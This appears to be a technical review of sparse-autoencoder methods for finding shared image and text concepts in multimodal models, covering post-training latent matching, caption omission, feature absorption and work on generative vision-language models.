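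The setting also excludes shrinkage, because in the propositions the column and the input together fix the activation. In a trained SAE, the encoder has its own weights, so it can lower the group-sparse penalty by making every activation slightly too small. For a latent that is active in one modality, the best activation is $z-\lambda/2$ instead of $z$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this adds 0.0006 to the squared error per latent, or 0.02 over 32 latents, and about half as much if the latents are shared. A penalised SAE may therefore reconstruct worse without having merged any directions.

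### Matching latents after training

The alternative in *Same Concept, Different Directions* is to leave the directions alone. The researchers train separate image and text SAEs without any penalty and correlate their latents over the training pairs, as they did when measuring the distance between directions. They then renumber the text latents so that the total correlation between latents with the same number is as high as possible:

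$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P}\ \text{tr}(CP),$$

where $C$ is the matrix of correlations and $P$ runs over all one-to-one renumberings. They leave out latents that are never active.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the renumbering with the highest total correlation without trying them all. The result can differ from the one obtained by matching the strongest pairs first. Suppose image latent 1 has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with text latents A and B, and image latent 2 has correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with them. Matching the strongest pair first gives 1–A and then 2–B, for a total of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm gives 1–B and 2–A, for a total of 1.2.

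Co-occurrence is therefore used only after training, and it can't damage reconstruction because renumbering doesn't change any direction or activation strength. Each concept ends up with one index and two directions, much as in VL-SAE, but here the image–caption pairs determine which directions belong together. One could train the SAEs on unpaired images and text and use pairs only for the matching.

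However, training the two SAEs separately does nothing to make them learn the same concepts. If the image SAE has latents for breeds of dog and the text SAE has latents for what dogs are doing, renumbering the latents cannot line them up. Even SAEs trained on the same data learn many different latents, and an image SAE and a text SAE probably differ more. A penalty during training can at least push both modalities towards the same concepts.

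### Tests on synthetic data

The researchers generated noisy 256-dimensional embeddings from 1,024 concepts shared by images and text, plus 512 found only in images and 512 found only in text. Each concept appeared in 1 per cent of inputs, with varying strength, so an image had about 15 active concepts on average. They compared a shared SAE with 8,192 latents against two separate SAEs with 4,096 each, all trained on 50,000 pairs with 16 active latents per input.

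One test varied the distance between a concept's image and text directions. When the directions coincided, the shared SAE had lower reconstruction error than the separate SAEs and recovered the true directions more accurately. When they were close but not identical, the shared SAE tended to assign both to the same column, and the separate SAEs did better on both measures.

This is slightly at odds with the paper's own theory. Corollary 1 implies that the shared SAE, which had 8,192 latents for 3,072 distinct directions in the data, should give every direction its own column. The paper suggests that dead latents can reduce the usable number. Training may also fail to find the solution with separate columns when one column already fits both directions fairly well.

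Another test fixed the cosine distance at 0.5 and varied the penalty weights around their original values. Raising the weight of the equal-energy penalty made the codes of matching pairs more alike, but the SAE recovered the true directions less well. Raising the weight of the group-sparse penalty eventually made the codes less alike and the recovery worse, as one would expect if latents were switching off. Matched separate SAEs had lower errors on both measures than SAEs trained with either penalty.

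These data suit matching unusually well, and much better than real captions do. The true correspondence is one-to-one, and an image and its caption contain every shared concept in equal amounts. Each concept appears in about 500 training pairs, so two latents that track it perfectly have a correlation of 1, while chance correlations are around 0.004.

### Results on CLIP

For the main comparison, the researchers trained every method on CLIP embeddings of 2.8 million image–text pairs from CC3M, with 32 active latents and the same total number of parameters. They tested retrieval on COCO and zero-shot classification on ImageNet, using only the codes. Recall and accuracy are percentages, averaged over three runs.

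| Method | Squared error (COCO) | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE, equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

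Matching more than doubles the recall of the best competing method in both directions. The correspondences found on CC3M also work on COCO, so they aren't specific to the training pairs. On ImageNet, however, the group-sparse penalty is slightly more accurate, and its lead is larger in most other settings. The next table gives image-to-text recall and ImageNet accuracy for those settings.

| Setting | Recall@1: shared | Recall@1: group-sparse | Recall@1: matched | ImageNet: shared | ImageNet: group-sparse | ImageNet: matched |
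|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 active latents | 3.0 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| 64 active latents | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 15.0 | 33.0 | 19.3 |
| BatchTopK | 6.3 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 28.0 | 22.8 |
| CLIP-L | 18.2 | 14.2 | 22.6 | 38.9 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 8.9 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 34.3 | 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 26.5 | 23.7 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 42.4 |

The group-sparse SAE does best on ImageNet in six of seven settings, counting the main experiment. On the two larger models, matching does worse on ImageNet than a shared SAE with no penalty. This may be because ImageNet has many narrow classes, and matching, unlike a shared encoder, has to estimate correlations between latents, which is hard when they are rarely active. Matching also gets worse at retrieval when the number of active latents rises from 32 to 64, even though reconstruction improves. The additional latents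 may capture details that the two SAEs divide up differently.

The reconstruction figures only weakly support the idea that merging causes the damage. Separate SAEs improve on the ordinary shared SAE by just 0.001. The group-sparse penalty adds 0.015 to the error, but shrinkage alone would add between 0.01 and 0.02 if the penalty weight was 0.05, the value Kaushik and colleagues used. The increase also grows with the number of active latents, from 0.003 at 16 to 0.028 at 64, which is also consistent with shrinkage. A more direct test would measure how far each shared column lies from the matched image and text directions.

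The equal-energy penalty had little effect. It raised image-to-text recall in three of the seven settings and lowered it in four, and it never changed the COCO reconstruction error by more than 0.001. These SAEs used TopK or BatchTopK, whereas the original work tested the penalty only with matching pursuit. The gains in that work may have depended on using the penalty with matching pursuit, although a different penalty weight could also explain the difference.

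Matching's large lead in retrieval may come partly from the choice of baselines. The group-sparse baseline seems to add only the penalty, without the full method's shared mask or separate offsets, while two separate SAEs get separate offsets automatically. The researchers also didn't try renumbering the shared SAE's text codes. If its image latent 12 and text latent 88 both track *red*, the Hungarian algorithm could pair them just as well. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the rise from 6.1 to 16.0 comes from separate training and how much from matching.

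Matched SAEs also steered best towards COCO's 80 object categories, on two measures of how highly images with the target object ranked. The test disadvantages a split dictionary, because the latent chosen from the captions may be text-only, in which case its direction moves an image towards the text region. The matched method adds an image direction instead.

The separate SAEs had higher monosemanticity scores across more latents. These scores were computed separately for images and text, with MetaCLIP as the external evaluation model. Renumbering the latents can't change the scores, so they support separate training but don't measure whether the matches are right.

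### Why Dhimoïla and colleagues found no damage

Dhimoïla and colleagues report that their penalty is neutral when the equal-energy assumption fails, but *Same Concept, Different Directions* reports that it improves alignment only by damaging the directions. Different penalty weights explain much of this conflict. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' test where the assumption failed, the cosine between a concept's two directions was 0.1 above the average similarity of matching pairs. CLIP's average image and caption embeddings are 0.72 apart on LAION, which caps that average similarity at 0.74, so the cosine was at most 0.84. By the estimate above, their weight of 0.0001 merges only directions with a cosine above about 0.95. It should therefore keep these directions separate and merge those in their other test, which had a cosine of 0.999, and this matches their results. The damage in *Same Concept,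 Different Directions* appears as the weight increases.

The damage also depends on the base SAE. Matching pursuit can select an averaged direction and correct it in a later step. Because it allows negative activations, a single correction column can serve both modalities, so they can share a latent without the loss that the one-latent propositions predict. This flexibility may also explain why such a small weight had a visible effect on CLIP with matching pursuit. If several dictionaries reconstruct the data almost equally well, a small weight can determine which one is learned.

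The synthetic data differ in ways that could favour either result. Dhimoïla and colleagues used one fixed strength, a strong modality direction and no spare latents. The later experiments used varying strengths, noise, private concepts and spare latents. They had no common modality offset, which is the part of the problem that a shared SAE with two offsets handles best.

The two papers differ most in what they use as ground truth. When directions were far apart, Dhimoïla and colleagues treated the image and text latents as truly separate, so an SAE succeeded if it kept them apart. In the later paper, the two directions still belong to one concept, and an SAE has to recover both and link them. A dictionary with latent 12 for images of baseball and latent 88 for captions about it would pass the earlier test and fail the later one. "Harmless" in the earlier work therefore means only that the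 penalty didn't create false shared latents. At that weight, the penalty probably can't connect concepts whose image and text directions differ.

### What one-to-one matching cannot express

Matching assumes that every image latent has exactly one counterpart in text. This seems safe for SAEs trained on the same kind of data. Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs from different random starting points to compare one-to-one matching with a rule that lets several latents share a partner. The two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. A one-to-one correspondence is less likely between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an image latent for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text latents.

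Suppose an image latent for surfing is active on 3 per cent of image–caption pairs, and the text SAE divides the captions of those pairs equally among three latents, *surfboard*, *surfer* and *riding a wave*. The image latent has a correlation of 0.57 with each text latent and of 1 with their sum. A one-to-one matching can match the image latent to only one of the three text latents. The image and caption then share no surfing latent in two thirds of the surfing pairs, and the other two text latents must be matched to other image latents.

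One-to-one matching also pairs latents that shouldn't have partners. An image latent for bad cropping gets a text latent because every active latent must be matched, and only the pair's correlation reveals the bad match. Discarding weakly correlated pairs would fix this. The surfing case would require a matrix of weights instead of just renumbering the latents, so that several text latents could add up to one image latent. That would probably help retrieval, but a concept would no longer correspond to a single latent in each modality.

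## What happens when captions omit things or concepts always appear together?

Any method that relies on co-occurrence in image–caption pairs can go wrong, because captions omit much of what a picture shows and some things nearly always appear together. Both problems arise whether the method uses co-occurrence in a penalty during training or for matching afterwards.

### Grass that captions rarely mention

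Suppose grass is visible in 30 per cent of images, but only a fifth of those images' captions mention it. A perfect image latent for grass is active on 30 per cent of images, and a perfect text latent is active on 6 per cent of captions. If both have strength 1 when active, grass has an energy of 0.30 in images and 0.06 in text. Grass is a shared concept, but it fails the equal-energy test because its energy is five times higher in images than in text.

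Dhimoïla and colleagues use more forgiving cut-offs. The image share of grass is 0.30/0.36, or 0.83, so a single latent for grass would still count as bimodal. It would count as image-only if captions mentioned grass for fewer than about 1 in 19 of the images that show it. Some of the image-only latents they found may therefore represent things that people can easily describe but usually leave out of captions.

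Omission also lowers correlations. If two latents are either off or at strength 1, and are active on shares $p$ and $q$ of the pairs and on both members of a share $r$, their correlation is

$$\frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

For grass, $p = 0.30$ and $q = r = 0.06$, which gives a correlation of 0.39. More data wouldn't raise it, because the latents are already perfect. For the correlation to reach 0.8, captions would have to mention grass for 72 per cent of the images that show it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* measures the distance between directions for latents with correlations of at least 0.8, so its measurement probably covers mostly concepts that captions mention reliably. Contrastive training should align those best, and the directions for a concept like grass could be further apart.

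### How omission changes the embeddings

The example assumes that grass is equally strong in image and caption embeddings, but it may not be. An image encoder has to produce an embedding close to the caption's without seeing the caption. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the best it can do is emphasise what captions usually mention, mostly objects, and give other details a smaller scale or fewer dimensions.

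This could change the energies in either direction. If grass had strength 0.45 in images and 1 in captions, its energy would be 0.06 in both, and it would pass the equal-energy test by coincidence. If its strength in images were 0.2, the average amount of grass in the captions of grass pictures, its energy would be five times as high in captions as in images.

Schrodi and colleagues tested the effect of omission by training CLIP-type models on synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness, size and other attributes. The captions always named the digit but named varying numbers of the other attributes. Models trained with fuller captions had a smaller modality gap, a weaker bias towards digits and higher accuracy. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They also trained five models, each with a different attribute always named in the captions,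 and each model became biased towards that attribute.

They then trained CLIP models on CC12M, a dataset of web images with captions, after removing half or three quarters of each caption. The gap was larger when more text was missing. This is good evidence that omission contributes to the gap in real data, although they show the effect on object bias only with the synthetic digits.

This bias depends on how often captions mention a thing when it is present, which can be very different from how common the word is. Schrodi and colleagues found that captions in LAION-2B mention attributes more often than objects, yet models trained on web data still tend to be biased towards objects. This makes omission hard to estimate by counting words. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, counted mentions of 146 visual concepts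 in LAION-400M. The average colour appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions and the average type of image post-processing in 0.012 per cent. They point out that these figures don't measure how many of the images had the colour or the post-processing.

Cai and colleagues also ask which factors an encoder keeps. In their model, a caption can omit a factor or sometimes misstate it, for example by calling a black cat red. They analyse a simplified contrastive objective that pulls paired embeddings together and spreads all embeddings out. At the optimum, both embeddings depend only on the factors that captions always state correctly, because an image embedding that varied with any other factor couldn't always match its caption's embedding. Like the earlier results on shared blocks, the theorem recovers these factors as a group, not individually.

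The theorem is too strict to describe grass well, because it doesn't cover factors that some captions mention and others leave out. It assumes the encoders have exactly as many output dimensions as there are reliable factors, and under that assumption they drop a factor completely even if captions misstate it only occasionally. The experiments are also fairly extreme, since they perturb the unreliable factors with a probability of 0.75 or 0.9.

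Within those settings, the results agree with the theory. In a simulation with ten independent factors, the embeddings predicted the mentioned factors almost perfectly ($R^2$ near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all ($R^2$ near 0). When the factors were correlated, the omitted ones became partly predictable from the others. Similarly, in rendered images of objects, captions that gave an object's position made its colour partly predictable.

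An SAE can't recover the concept of grass if the encoder has discarded the information about it, however good the training captions are. And if grass is predictable only because the embedding encodes other things that often appear with it, a latent that seems to detect grass may actually be detecting those things.

### Cows that always stand on grass

Now suppose that cows appear in 10 per cent of images, always on grass, and that captions always mention them. Captions still mention grass for a fifth of grass pictures, whether or not there is a cow. With perfect latents, the correlations are:

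| | Text latent *grass* (6% of captions) | Text latent *cow* (10% of captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Image latent *grass* (30% of images) | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Image latent *cow* (10% of images) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The image latent for grass correlates more with the text latent for *cow* than with the one for *grass*. Both text latents are active only when the picture shows grass, so the one active more often, *cow*, has the higher correlation. The correlations would be equal if captions mentioned grass for a third of the images that show it.

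One-to-one matching still gets this case right. Pairing *grass* with *grass* and *cow* with *cow* gives a total correlation of 1.39, compared with 0.71 for the other arrangement, because the image and text latents for *cow* are so strongly correlated. Matching each image latent separately to its best text latent would wrongly pair the image latent for *grass* with the text latent for *cow*.

But this protection depends on the image SAE having a latent for cows. Without one, matching pairs the image latent for grass with the text latent for *cow*, because 0.51 is more than 0.39. Someone who added this image direction to an embedding to retrieve cows would then retrieve lawns and football pitches.

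Uncorrected co-activation, the first factor of the Bridge Score, has the same problem. It is 0.10 for *grass* in images with *cow* in text, but only 0.06 for *grass* in both. The Bridge Score multiplies co-activation by the similarity of the two directions, which may correct the error. If the image and text directions for *grass* had a similarity of 0.58, as those for *baseball* do, the correct link would score higher as long as the similarity between the image direction for *grass* and the text direction for *cow* was below 0.35. Using directions as well as correlations might make matching more reliable, but it would also favour concepts whose directions are already close.

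### How an SAE can lose the cow latent

An image SAE may lack a cow latent because it has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE mixes concepts without their own latents into the latents of correlated concepts, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose *grass* and *cow* have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE has a single latent for both, whose activation is the dot product of its direction with the input. If the latent's direction is exactly *grass*, the SAE can't reconstruct *cow* at all, and its average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is 0.92 of *grass* plus 0.38 of *cow*, which lowers the error to 0.059. This latent is active on all grass pictures but more strongly on those with cows. Its correlation is 0.67 with the text latent for *cow* and 0.38 with the one for *grass*, so the wrong match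 has the higher correlation by an even larger margin than before.

The same calculation agrees with a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and a second was active only when the first was, on a fifth of those inputs. The calculation predicts that the latent should contain 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first, and they measured about 0.25. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the second feature doesn't make the latent active more often.

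They also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on language models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the original directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. An old latent's direction should shift in this way if it had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. CLIP embeddings may contain fewer concepts, so these sizes can't be compared directly with those of CLIP SAEs.

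A wider SAE avoids hedging but can have the opposite problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. If cows are always on grass, the SAE can represent a cow picture with one latent for *cow + grass* and leave the *grass* latent off. It still reconstructs the picture exactly, using one active latent instead of two. The *grass* latent then looks like a grass detector but does not activate when there is a cow.

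In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, a latent that was active on words beginning with S was not active on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and it supplied the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the first-letter direction from this latent, it no longer affected the model's ability to name the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

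Absorption may affect images and text differently. Cows always appear with grass in the photographs, but most captions that mention a cow don't mention grass. An image SAE could therefore learn *grass without a cow* and *cow + grass*, while a text SAE learns *grass* and *cow*. Matching would still pair *cow + grass* with *cow* and *grass without a cow* with *grass*. The correlation for the cow pair stays at 1, although the correlation for the grass pair falls from 0.39 to 0.29. But the *cow + grass* direction would contain as much grass as cow, so using it to steer towards cows would add grass too.

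Captions that mention cows without grass help separate the two concepts, because reconstructing them encourages a shared SAE to learn a direction for *cow* alone. Suppose a picture of a cow on grass is captioned "a cow". Separate latents for *cow* and *grass* give a code similarity of 0.71, while a combined latent for the picture and a *cow* latent for the caption give 0. The equal-energy penalty therefore favours separating the concepts. The group-sparse penalty is 2.41 in both cases, so it favours neither. If the caption also mentions grass, the group-sparse penalty is lower with the combined latent, at 2 instead of 2.83.

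### Captions attached to the wrong images

Some pairs are mismatched. Cai and colleagues cite a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips and captions didn't correspond. Random mismatches are easier to deal with than omission. When a share $\varepsilon$ of images have captions drawn at random from the whole dataset, every correlation is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. With half of the captions wrong, the correlation for *grass* falls from 0.39 to 0.19 and for *cow* from 1 to 0.5, but the best matching and the energies stay the same.

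Random mismatches between images and captions mainly weaken correlations, making them harder to distinguish from chance, especially for rare concepts. Mismatches that follow a pattern are more harmful. If a website used the caption "a cow" for all its countryside pictures, the text latent for *cow* would become an even better match for *grass*, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for this wrong match.

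*Same Concept, Different Directions* acknowledges that co-activation may be a less accurate guide to shared concepts when data is noisy or weakly aligned. Its synthetic tests provide little evidence about incomplete captions or concepts that appear together, such as grass and cows, because the test captions omit no shared concepts and the concepts occur independently of one another.

### Remedies

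Richer captions have the most direct support, but the evidence comes from training encoders. Schrodi and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found that encoders trained with fuller captions represented more of the image. Keeping the encoder and writing better captions only for the pairs used to train or match SAEs would require less training, but these experiments don't test that option. In the example, mentioning grass whenever it appears would raise its correlation from 0.39 to 1, provided that both encoders represent it clearly.

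Fuller captions aren't always better, either. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, including more factors helped classification when the data stayed the same, but leaving out factors whose distribution later changed could improve classification on the changed data. A caption writer who wants a model to recognise cows anywhere might therefore leave out grass deliberately. If the aim is to recover concepts, though, this would make grass harder to find.

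More varied images would reduce the confusion. If about 17 per cent of cow pictures showed no grass, and grass were still visible in 30 per cent of all images, the image latent for grass would correlate equally with both text latents. If even fewer cow pictures showed grass, it would correlate more strongly with the correct one. In toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE with enough latents recovered two correlated features that sometimes occurred separately. But the correlation was weaker than in this example, and they didn't test images.

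Changing the SAE can reduce absorption and hedging but has not eliminated either. Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. This discourages absorption, because a general latent like *grass* has to be useful for reconstruction even when more specific latents are excluded. But the small inner groups behave like narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between absorption and hedging by changing how much each group counts in the loss, though both problems remained.

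Kaushik and colleagues have only proposed combining mostly unpaired data with a small number of carefully captioned pairs. This approach should work better for common concepts than for rare ones. Suppose a concept appears in 1 in 10,000 images and captions mention it a fifth of the time. The 2.8 million pairs in CC3M would contain about 56 pairs in which both the image and the caption express it. A random 1 per cent of CC3M would contain about 0.6 such pairs on average, which isn't enough to match anything. Choosing pairs that are likely to contain rare concepts would make better use of a small captioning budget, but it would also change how often concepts appear together.

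## Does the approach carry over to models that generate text from images?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that turn each image into one vector and each caption into another. SPARC's use of DINOv2 and the audio–text results also follow this format. A generative vision-language model such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL instead cuts an image into patches, gives each patch its own vector, and feeds these to a language model along with the vectors for the text tokens. It can then describe the image or answer questions about it, but no single pair of vectors represents the image and its caption.

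### From one pair to thousands

LLaVA-NeXT, the model that Lanza and colleagues studied, divides an image into a grid of 576 patches. If a dog covers 58 of them and the caption has ten tokens, one of which is "dog", there are 5,760 pairs of a patch and a token, and only 58 of them link the dog to its name. A penalty that treated every pair as a match would be wrong about 99 per cent of them.

The obvious alternative is to average each latent's activation over all patches and over all tokens. This again gives one code per image and one per caption, but the average depends on how much of the image or caption the concept takes up. If the *dog* latent has strength 1 wherever it is active, it averages 0.1 in both the image and the caption, but it would average 0.5 in the image if the dog filled half the picture. Equal energy would then require things to fill about the same fraction of a picture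 as their names fill of a caption. Taking the maximum instead of the average removes this dependence on size, but activation on a single stray patch then counts as much as activation across a whole dog.

Two further problems come from the language model. Its vectors change from layer to layer, so an SAE trained on one layer may not work on another. And when text follows an image, each token's vector can include information from the image patches before it. A latent may then be active on both a dog and the word "animal" because the network copied information from the image to the text, not because it represents dogs the same way in images and text. This can't happen in CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, but in a generative model one would have to process the image and the caption separately to prevent it.

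### Grouping patches into regions

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) presents a structured sparse autoencoder (S²AE) that does not pair image patches with words. A single TopK SAE with 114,688 latents encodes both patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the added penalties apply only to the patches. Liao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of layers 5, 10, 15 and 20.

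They first divide each image into 20 regions, grouping patches that are close together and attend strongly to each other. Let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ on which latent $j$ is active. With $G$ regions and $N$ latents, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g.$$

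The exclusive penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}}$ discourages a latent from being active in several regions. A latent active on nine patches adds 9 to the sum if the patches are all in one region, and 81 if they are in nine different regions. The group penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}$ encourages the patches of a region to share a few latents.

Liao and colleagues measured how well the patches that activate a latent overlap with the best-fitting region (mIoU, where 1 is a perfect fit). They report an average gain of 6.06 per cent, apparently in percentage points, with the score at layer 15 rising from 0.516 to 0.594. Explained variance stayed above 0.99, and the average number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215. However, the test regions come from the same grouping procedure as the training regions, so some gain is to be expected. In an ablation, the active latents were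 also less consistent across patches within a region than with an ordinary SAE (0.153 against 0.199), although such consistency was one of the method's aims.

To see whether the latents were shared, Liao and colleagues had a language model summarise the images and the texts that most activated each latent, then compare the two summaries. The last column below is the product of the two rates. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary SAE first, then for S²AE.

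| Layer | Multimodal latents | Consistent, among multimodal | Multimodal and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The paper emphasises the middle column, which improved at every layer. But far fewer latents were multimodal, so the share of latents that were both multimodal and consistent fell at three of the four layers. The paper also reports that multimodal latents became more monosemantic on both images and text. Some of that gain may come from less coherent latents leaving the multimodal group, because the average monosemanticity score for images across multimodal and image-only latents together rose only at layer 5 and fell slightly at the other layers.

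The exclusive penalty may make image latents correspond less well to text. Suppose two dogs appear in different regions of a picture, each covering nine patches. One latent for both dogs adds 36 to the sum, while a separate latent for each adds 18 in total. If anything distinguishes the dogs, such as breed or position, the penalty favours two latents, even though the caption might be "two dogs". Liao and colleagues show a case in which S²AE used separate latents for individual people, while the ordinary SAE used one latent for "person". They count this as an improvement, which it probably is for locating people in an image.

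S²AE trains on images and their captions, but its loss would be the same if the captions were shuffled. Its results are relevant to concept recovery, though they mostly concern whether image latents follow coherent regions. They also include a latent that is active in both modalities but carries nothing shared. It detects pugs in images, while its associated texts centre on the word "umpire".

### Counting shared concepts in an existing SAE

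Lanza and colleagues took an existing SAE for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B and examined 5,000 of its roughly 131,000 latents. They averaged each latent's activations over patches and over tokens, then described the latent using the five examples from each modality that activated it most. This produced 2,291 textual concepts and 470 visual ones, in addition to the 132 multimodal concepts mentioned earlier. The multimodal count depends heavily on the similarity threshold.

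So about 5 per cent of the labelled latents were multimodal, compared with 66 to 77 per cent in the ordinary SAEs of Liao and colleagues. Much of this difference must come from definitions and data. Liao and colleagues count a latent as multimodal before checking that its two summaries agree, and they used a different model, different layers and an SAE trained on captions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many concepts a generative model shares between images and text.

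This study uses the image–text pairing only to name the latents. The larger model receives the question and answer with each masked image, and the full image with each highlighted text, which helps it write more specific descriptions. CLIP ranked the correct image description first for 45 per cent of latents, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier method. But the extra context could make the two descriptions of one latent more alike, since each draws on the other modality. LLaVA-NeXT also processed each image and its text together, so some "textual" latents may respond to image information that the model had copied into the text.

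Lanza and colleagues also set one latent of each type to about 20 times the average activation while the model wrote a story. The multimodal latent seemed to change the story most, but this evidence is anecdotal because they tested only one latent per type.

### Training two frozen models to share latents

*SAVERA* makes the most direct use of co-occurrence. It connects the image model DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna-7B, which were not trained together, and leaves the weights of both unchanged. A shared encoder with 16,384 latents encodes image patches and text tokens. A small network, the Bridge, then translates the image codes into a form closer to text, and the shared encoder encodes the result again.

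Training on CC3M pairs aligns the Bridge codes with the caption codes in two ways, both after pooling. A contrastive loss brings the pooled codes of each pair together, as in SigLIP. The other loss works on individual latents. It samples $q$ of them and computes the correlation $C_{jk}$, over pairs, between latent $j$ on the image side and latent $k$ on captions. Besides a contrastive term, it contains

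$$\frac{\lambda_1}{q}\sum_k (1-C_{kk})^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{q^2}\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2,$$

which is lowest when each latent correlates perfectly with itself across modalities and not at all with any other. *Same Concept, Different Directions* uses a similar table of correlations to match latents after training, whereas *SAVERA* makes the correlations a training target.

Once the correlations form a perfect diagonal, rotating the latents doesn't change them, just as it doesn't change the inner product of two codes. Separating *red* from *car* therefore still depends on sparsity. The loss also penalises real correlations, such as the one between *grass* in images and *cow* in captions, though this penalty has a small weight.

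The table compares versions with and without each loss. Recall is the percentage of images whose own caption ranked first, and CIDEr measures how closely the generated captions match human ones.

| Alignment during training | Correlation of matching latents | Recall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 13.2 | 0.462 |
| Whole codes | 0.20 | 20.5 | 0.485 |
| Individual latents | 0.42 | 16.8 | 0.478 |
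| Both | 0.56 | 24.2 | 0.501 |

Aligning whole codes improved retrieval and captions but left individual latents only weakly correlated. Aligning individual latents doubled that correlation but gave slightly worse captions. Task performance is therefore a poor guide to whether individual latents are shared, and most of the main results in *SAVERA* are task scores. The full system, which also lets Vicuna use the original image codes, reached a CIDEr of 0.562, compared with 0.511 for the best alternative connector.

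The best evidence about concepts comes from an intervention on 13 concepts and 156 images. For each concept, the researchers used correlations on CC3M pairs to find four image latents linked to the relevant text latents, then changed those image latents on 128 patches. They scaled the change so the decoded features kept a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the originals. The target concept's mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.273 with the true links but fell by 0.029 when the links were shuffled. Mentions of the target in generated captions rose by 5.1 percentage points with the true links and by 0.4 with shuffled ones.

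Shuffling the learned links is a stronger control than most in the field, and it shows that the links carry information. It doesn't test the alignment losses themselves, because the researchers shuffled the links after training instead of retraining on shuffled captions. Linking image latents directly to text latents worked slightly better than going through the Bridge, so much of the effect may come from matching latents after training.

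### Models that never trained together

If matching after training can link two frozen models, one would expect their latents to be correlated to begin with. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, tested this on 21 encoders. They trained a separate SAE on each layer of each model and used image–caption pairs only afterwards, to compare latents. Each image or text contributes one global vector to the comparison, which avoids the problem of pairing patches with words. For encoders $A$ and $B$, their score is

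$$\text{wMPPC}_{A\to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\max_j \rho_{ij}}{\sum_i S_i},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between latent $i$ of $A$ and latent $j$ of $B$, and $S_i$ is the total activation of latent $i$. Several latents of $A$ can therefore have the same best partner in $B$. The table gives averages over ten large encoders.

| Data and layers | Image to image | Image to text | Text to image | Text to text |
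|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all layers | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| COCO, last layer | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| LAION, last layer | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.308 |

Restricting the comparison to the last layer greatly reduced the scores within a modality but not between modalities. Cornet and colleagues conclude that most of what image and text encoders share is in their last layers. This doesn't mean one should look only at the last layer of a generative model, because its language model receives image vectors that a vision encoder has already processed. In the ordinary SAEs of Liao and colleagues, the proportion of multimodal latents with consistent summaries was similar at all four layers.

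Joint training made surprisingly little difference to the scores. The last-layer score from CLIP's image encoder to its own text encoder was 0.220, while the score from DINOv2 to BERT, a language model trained only on text, was 0.216. Models trained separately may learn many of the same concepts, as *SAVERA* assumes. But the score may also be insensitive to alignment. The score from SigLIP2's text encoder to its own image encoder was only 0.062, although SigLIP2 matches images and text very well.

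Low scores also don't necessarily mean that the encoders represent different concepts, because captions that omit things shown in the image lower the correlation even between perfect latents. The lower scores on LAION's web captions fit this explanation, and Cornet and colleagues attribute them to weaker alignment between images and captions.

Cornet and colleagues correlate a latent's scores before the step that makes the code sparse, as does *SAVERA* in the correlations it trains. A latent like the one that Papadimitriou and colleagues plotted, with overlapping scores on either side of the cut-off, could therefore look shared in these correlations and still be unimodal in the codes. The study by Cornet and colleagues is about concepts rather than task performance, but its evidence is more about similar patterns of scores than about shared sparse latents.

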